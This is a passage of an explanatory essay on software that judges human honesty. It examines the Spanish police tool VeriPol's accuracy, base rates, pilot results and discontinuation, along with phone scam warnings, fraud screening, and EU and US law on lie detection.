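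VeriPol also analyzes an officer's written account of the story, not the complainant's own words. In AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*, one officer said they never transcribe exactly what the person tells them. Martínez Garay's team points out that an officer who doubts a story may write it up differently. VeriPol could then be detecting the officer's suspicion and presenting it as independent evidence.

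The developers tested VeriPol on each report after training it on all the others. It flagged 545 of the 588 false reports and 52 of the 534 true ones, for an accuracy of 91.5%. Two other officers who read 659 of the reports judged 76% and 73% of them correctly, compared with 93% for VeriPol.

These figures are probably too high. Removing the doubtful reports made the test easier than real police work. The developers also used the labels to choose which words and features VeriPol would count. If they did this once for the whole collection, every report influenced the features used to judge it. The paper is unclear about this, but its settings imply a single set of 160 features. The same method scored 97.5% on 800 positive hotel reviews, where earlier classifiers had reached about 90%, and such a large gain from counting words is another reason to doubt the figures.

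### How many flags would have been right

Even if the published error rates are correct, the value of a flag depends on how many reports are false. Spanish police had proved 3.98% of the robbery reports from 2015 false. The developers thought the real figure might be about 57%, because more than 80% of robberies were unsolved and the department best at exposing false reports had proved 57.68% of the reports it received false. That department's figure is based on only about 267 reports, of which 154 were proved false. An unsolved robbery isn't evidence of a lie, since street robbers are often hard to identify.

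If b is the share of reports that are false, then

precision = (b × lie accuracy) / (b × lie accuracy + (1 − b) × false-positive rate)

With the official figure, this gives

(0.0398 × 0.927) / (0.0398 × 0.927 + 0.9602 × 0.097) ≈ 0.28

The table shows what VeriPol would do with 10,000 reports under each assumption.

| | 3.98% of reports false | 57% of reports false |
|---|---|---|
| False reports flagged | 369 | 5,283 |
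| False reports missed | 29 | 417 |
| True reports flagged | 935 | 419 |
| Share of flags that are right | 28% | 93% |

VeriPol's overall accuracy would be about 90% in the first case, below the 96% an officer would achieve by believing everyone. The official figure for false reports is a minimum, because some go undiscovered. But most of VeriPol's flags would be right only if at least 9.5% of reports were false.

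The main evidence for a higher precision comes from a pilot in June 2017, when the developers tried VeriPol for a week each in Murcia and Málaga. Officers interviewed people whose reports had high scores and counted a report as false only if the person confessed. About 84% of those interviewed confessed. The developers call this a lower limit on VeriPol's precision, since some liars may not have confessed. That holds only if the people interviewed were typical of everyone VeriPol flagged, and if nobody confessed to a lie they hadn't told. Cardiff University's *Scientists develop lie detector test for written text* (2018) reports an accuracy of over 80%, which probably refers to this confession rate. If so, the figure is an estimate of precision, not accuracy.

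A precision of 84% would fit the published error rates if about 35% of the reports were false. That may have been true in the pilot, since VeriPol scored every unsolved robbery from the first half of 2017 as well as the new ones, and unsolved cases are likely to include a higher share of false reports than robbery cases in general.

The backlog also makes the pilot's productivity figures hard to interpret. *Applications of Data Science in Policing* (Liberatore, Quijano-Sánchez and Camacho-Collados) reports that officers closed 31 false cases in Murcia and 49 in Málaga, compared with averages of about 3 and 12 for all of June in earlier years. (The text of the developers' main paper gives lower counts, 25 and 39.) Two specialists in false reports came to each city to supervise. No station received the specialists without the software, so the pilot doesn't show how much of the increase was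 due to VeriPol.

### Six years in police stations

Investigators could choose whether to use VeriPol. If they pressed a button, they got a score and could then call the complainant back for another interview. Police told Martínez Garay's team that they had trained 670 officers, mainly in how to conduct this interview, and had asked them to be polite because the person might be telling the truth. Complainants could still face serious consequences, because inventing a robbery is a crime in Spain. Scientific American's *An Algorithm That Can Spot When People Lie to the Police* reported that the tool had helped lead to the detention of several suspects.

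The Interior Ministry told AlgorithmWatch that VeriPol processed 49,702 complaints in 2019 and that 2,338 of these led to a case for inventing a crime. A ministry source also said that VeriPol flagged about one complaint in 20. In the developers' test, it flagged nearly one true report in ten. At that rate, it would have flagged about twice as many complaints as the source said, even if none were false. The lower figure may mean that police used a stricter cut-off, or that the source was counting the cases officers opened, which were also about one in 20.

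The figures from daily use also suggest that the 57% estimate is too high. According to the ministry, VeriPol processed about a third of the relevant complaints. If 57% of complaints had been false, and if officers had followed up every flag and people had confessed as often as in the pilot, the police would have exposed about 16% of all robbery reports as false. In 2019 they exposed 4%. Officers surely ignored some flags, but they would have had to ignore about three quarters of them to explain the difference.

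Police officials argued that VeriPol also worked as a deterrent. One commissioner said in March 2019 that the share of reports found to be false had fallen by 40% in the first two months of the year. Figures that the police later gave Martínez Garay's team show a fall of only 11% for the whole year, from 4.45% to 3.96%. The number of false reports had already dropped by a quarter between 2015 and 2017, before VeriPol was launched.

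A change in the law may also explain the fall in recorded false reports. Since 2015, Spanish police have generally kept robbery reports with no known suspect instead of sending them to a judge. The Supreme Court decided in 2018 that inventing a robbery in such a report is not the crime of simulating an offence, because the crime requires the lie to set off court proceedings. Officers therefore had less reason to record reports as false. The team also noticed that an increase in detected false reports counted in VeriPol's favour during the pilot, but a decrease did after the launch.

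Use of VeriPol then collapsed to 3,762 queries in the first ten months of 2022. The developers had let the police use it for free but wanted payment for updates, and the two sides had not yet signed an agreement. Apart from about 1,000 reports added in the first year, VeriPol still relied on the language and stolen goods in reports from 2015. Police told the researchers that they didn't want to encourage its use until someone updated it. All 21 officers surveyed after the pilot had thought it useful, but some officers AlgorithmWatch later interviewed found it inaccurate.

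Spain's National Police stopped using VeriPol on 21 October 2024, according to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025). The ministry said this was because VeriPol's results weren't valid in judicial proceedings. This explanation is puzzling because the developers had always described VeriPol as an aid to investigators, not as evidence for a court. The decision came three months after the EU published its AI Act and a few weeks after the Valencia report. Either may have contributed, but the ministry hasn't said that they did. It also refused to release usage data, so outsiders can't check how many honest people VeriPol flagged.

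The police treated a complaint as false only after a confession, which protected honest people from being recorded as liars. But when VeriPol flagged someone who didn't confess, the police couldn't tell from their records whether VeriPol was wrong or the person had lied.

### Scam warnings on phones

Scam warnings reach far more people than VeriPol did, and the person who sees the warning decides what to do. Google offers them for text messages and phone calls on Android. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* states that the message warnings are available in more than 20 countries and that some phones analyse messages with Google's language model Gemini, which runs on the phone. For calls, the software listens for speech patterns common in fraud. Android Authority's *Google's Scam Detection is now on the Galaxy S26* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Google extended the call warnings from its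 own Pixel phones to Samsung's latest models. If a call seems suspicious, the phone makes a sound and vibrates to make the user look at the screen.

The user has to turn the call warnings on, and Google says the phone neither stores the conversation nor sends it anywhere. For texts, however, The Stack reports that Google may briefly process the contents of unencrypted messages to detect spam.

The call warnings never apply to people in the user's contacts, which protects privacy and should also prevent many false alarms. Suppose that one call in 1,000 is a scam and that nine in ten calls come from contacts, none of whom are scammers. Among the remaining calls, one in 100 is a scam. If a detector catches 80% of scams and flags 1% of honest calls, 7% of its warnings would be correct if it monitored every call, but 45% would be correct if it ignored contacts. However, a detector that ignores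 contacts can't warn about a scammer who has taken over a friend's number.

The public evidence for these warnings comes from Google. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* reports that Gemini Nano, the small model used for calls, outperformed other models in the company's tests. That comparison doesn't show how often honest callers set off alerts or how much money the alerts have saved. Google's help page *Use Scam Detection* warns that the feature "is not 100% accurate". Other companies have put language models into email filters and browser extensions, although the best model Topcuoglu and colleagues tested was right only about 65% of the time. Several of those researchers work for Gen Digital, a security company, so they had little commercial reason to make the technology look bad.

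Some fraud warnings are based on what people do on their phones. In a pilot with the British banks Monzo, NatWest and Revolut, Google (2025) planned to warn people who opened their banking app while sharing their screen during a call with an unknown contact. They could then end both the call and the screen sharing with one tap. Scammers often ask victims to share their screens, and strangers rarely have a legitimate reason to see someone's bank account. The phone can detect this situation without understanding the conversation, so a scammer can't avoid the warning by sounding honest. Google said it would assess the pilot before a wider release.

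To test whether the alerts help, the researchers could switch them on for a random half of the volunteers and compare how much money each half lost to fraud. This would be better than counting how many users hang up after an alert, since some would have hung up anyway and others would have been talking to an honest caller. The researchers would also need to check a sample of flagged calls to see how many were legitimate.

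### Insurance claims, benefits and posts

VeriPol partly served to screen insurance claims, since a claimant usually needs a police report to show that a robbery took place. Much of the other fraud software that insurers and benefit offices use looks for patterns such as duplicate invoices or several claimants sharing a bank account. These patterns can be checked against records and don't depend on how the claimant tells the story.

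The better-known attempts to judge claimants' honesty directly have used voices or video. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tried software that looked for signs of lying in the voices of people claiming benefits by phone, and dropped the idea in 2010 after inconsistent results. In 2021, the American insurer Lemonade said on Twitter that its AI detected non-verbal signs of fraud in videos that customers made about their claims. After an outcry, it deleted the posts and denied rejecting claims because of people's physical features. Neither case shows how well a language model would judge a written claim. An insurer could find out by testing one on old claims that investigators had settled with independent evidence, such as a repair record or a recovered item.

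Social-media platforms mostly label posts as false or misleading, not as lies. On X, AI programs have been able to propose Community Notes since 2025. A note appears under a post only if users who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful, and the post stays up. Under its fact-checking programme, which ended in the United States in 2025, Meta reduced the reach of posts that fact-checkers had rated false and used software to find copies of them. An author could lose most of their audience this way whether they had made an honest mistake or set out to deceive.

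### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets strict duties for others, classed as high-risk. *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* describes two lower categories, one with transparency duties and one with no specific obligations. The high-risk list includes "polygraphs or similar tools" that police or border authorities use. The Act doesn't define "similar tools", but software that estimates for the police whether someone is lying would very likely qualify. A high-risk system is legal if its provider tests and documents it, declares its accuracy and makes human oversight possible. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, so a tool that detects lies no better than the average person could in principle comply.

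These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, including lie detection by police, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a guide by the software company Belitsoft, high-risk systems must also appear in a public EU database from 2 December 2027. But the Act puts entries for police systems in a section that the public can't see.

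The Act bans using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality. This ban probably wouldn't have covered VeriPol, which scored a statement about a past event. In Principle's *Monitoring fraud under the Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the ban addresses a concern that AI makes it easier to penalise people before any court has convicted them. An insurer that delays a payment because software flags the claimant's story as possibly false raises the same concern, but the Act's high-risk list doesn't mention screening property claims. The Act also restricts software that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data such as faces or voices, but that restriction doesn't cover text analysis.

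Other EU rules fill some of the gaps. Data-protection law limits important decisions made entirely by machine, although an organisation can avoid that limit by having a person make the final decision. The law also helps only if the organisation accepts that it applies. Spanish police told Martínez Garay's team that VeriPol processed no personal data, so the police hadn't assessed its effect on privacy. The researchers disagreed, since every report concerns an identifiable person. If a social media platform removes or demotes a post for breaking its rules, the Digital Services Act requires it to tell the author why and whether software was involved. The author can then appeal.

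The main federal limit on lie detectors in the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, stops most private employers from using them on staff and job applicants. Its definition of a lie detector includes any "similar device" used to give an opinion about a person's honesty, which could be read broadly enough to cover software. But the Labor Department's regulations exclude written honesty tests, even when a machine scores them, so the law may not cover a program that analyses an employee's written statement. Massachusetts has a broader law that explicitly covers written examinations. Both laws are about employment, so neither would stop an insurer from running customers' claims through a language model.

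### How sure a detector has to be

Whether to act on a flag depends on the harm of being wrong as well as on the detector's accuracy. If B is the benefit of acting when the person is lying, C is the cost of acting when they are sincere, and p is the probability that a flagged person is lying, then acting does more good than harm when

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a scam would cost someone £1,000 and half of the people who see a warning follow it. A warning about a real scammer then saves £500 on average. If a false alarm costs £5 in time and annoyance, a warning is worthwhile whenever the probability that the caller is a scammer is above 1%. An accusation needs far more certainty. If accusing a real robbery victim is ten times as bad as letting a false report go, the probability that the report is false has to be above 91%. Based on the official share of false reports, a report flagged by VeriPol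 had only a 28% chance of being false.

Private warnings can also do harm that this calculation leaves out. People who see many false alarms may start to ignore real ones. An honest caller, such as a small business phoning a new customer, may lose the sale and never learn that the customer's phone flagged the call as a likely scam. Still, the user can easily find out whether the call was genuine, and clear an honest caller, by hanging up and ringing the company's published number.

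The case for using a tool like VeriPol depends on police treating its flag as a reason to look for evidence. Given the developers' error rates and the official base rate, it would have flagged 13% of reports, including 93% of the false ones. Police can't investigate every robbery thoroughly, and officers already rely on their own suspicions, which may be less accurate and consistent than the tool. Asking for a receipt or checking a street camera puts little burden on an honest victim, and the footage might help catch the robber.

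The argument against using VeriPol is that a flag often changes how officers treat a person before they find any evidence. After a flag, officers usually interviewed the complainant to find out whether they had lied. If the official base rate is right, about seven in ten of the people flagged would have been real victims, and some might not report the next crime. Martínez Garay's team also warns that people who speak little Spanish, or speak it differently from the people in the training reports, could face more false flags, but nobody had checked whether they did.

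Police forces and security agencies have also spent heavily on lie detection before knowing whether it worked. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* reports that US airport security spent $900 million between 2007 and 2013 training staff to spot suspicious behaviour, including fleeting facial expressions, without validating the method. VeriPol cost much less, and police told the Valencia researchers that a free tool would pay for itself by catching a single false report. That calculation left out the officers' time and the harm of doubting a real victim.

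The police could have tested VeriPol before giving it to investigators by scoring new reports for several months without showing anyone the results. They could then have investigated a random sample of both flagged and unflagged reports equally thoroughly. Some cases would have remained unsolved, but among the rest, the police could have counted the genuine reports VeriPol had flagged and the false ones it had missed.
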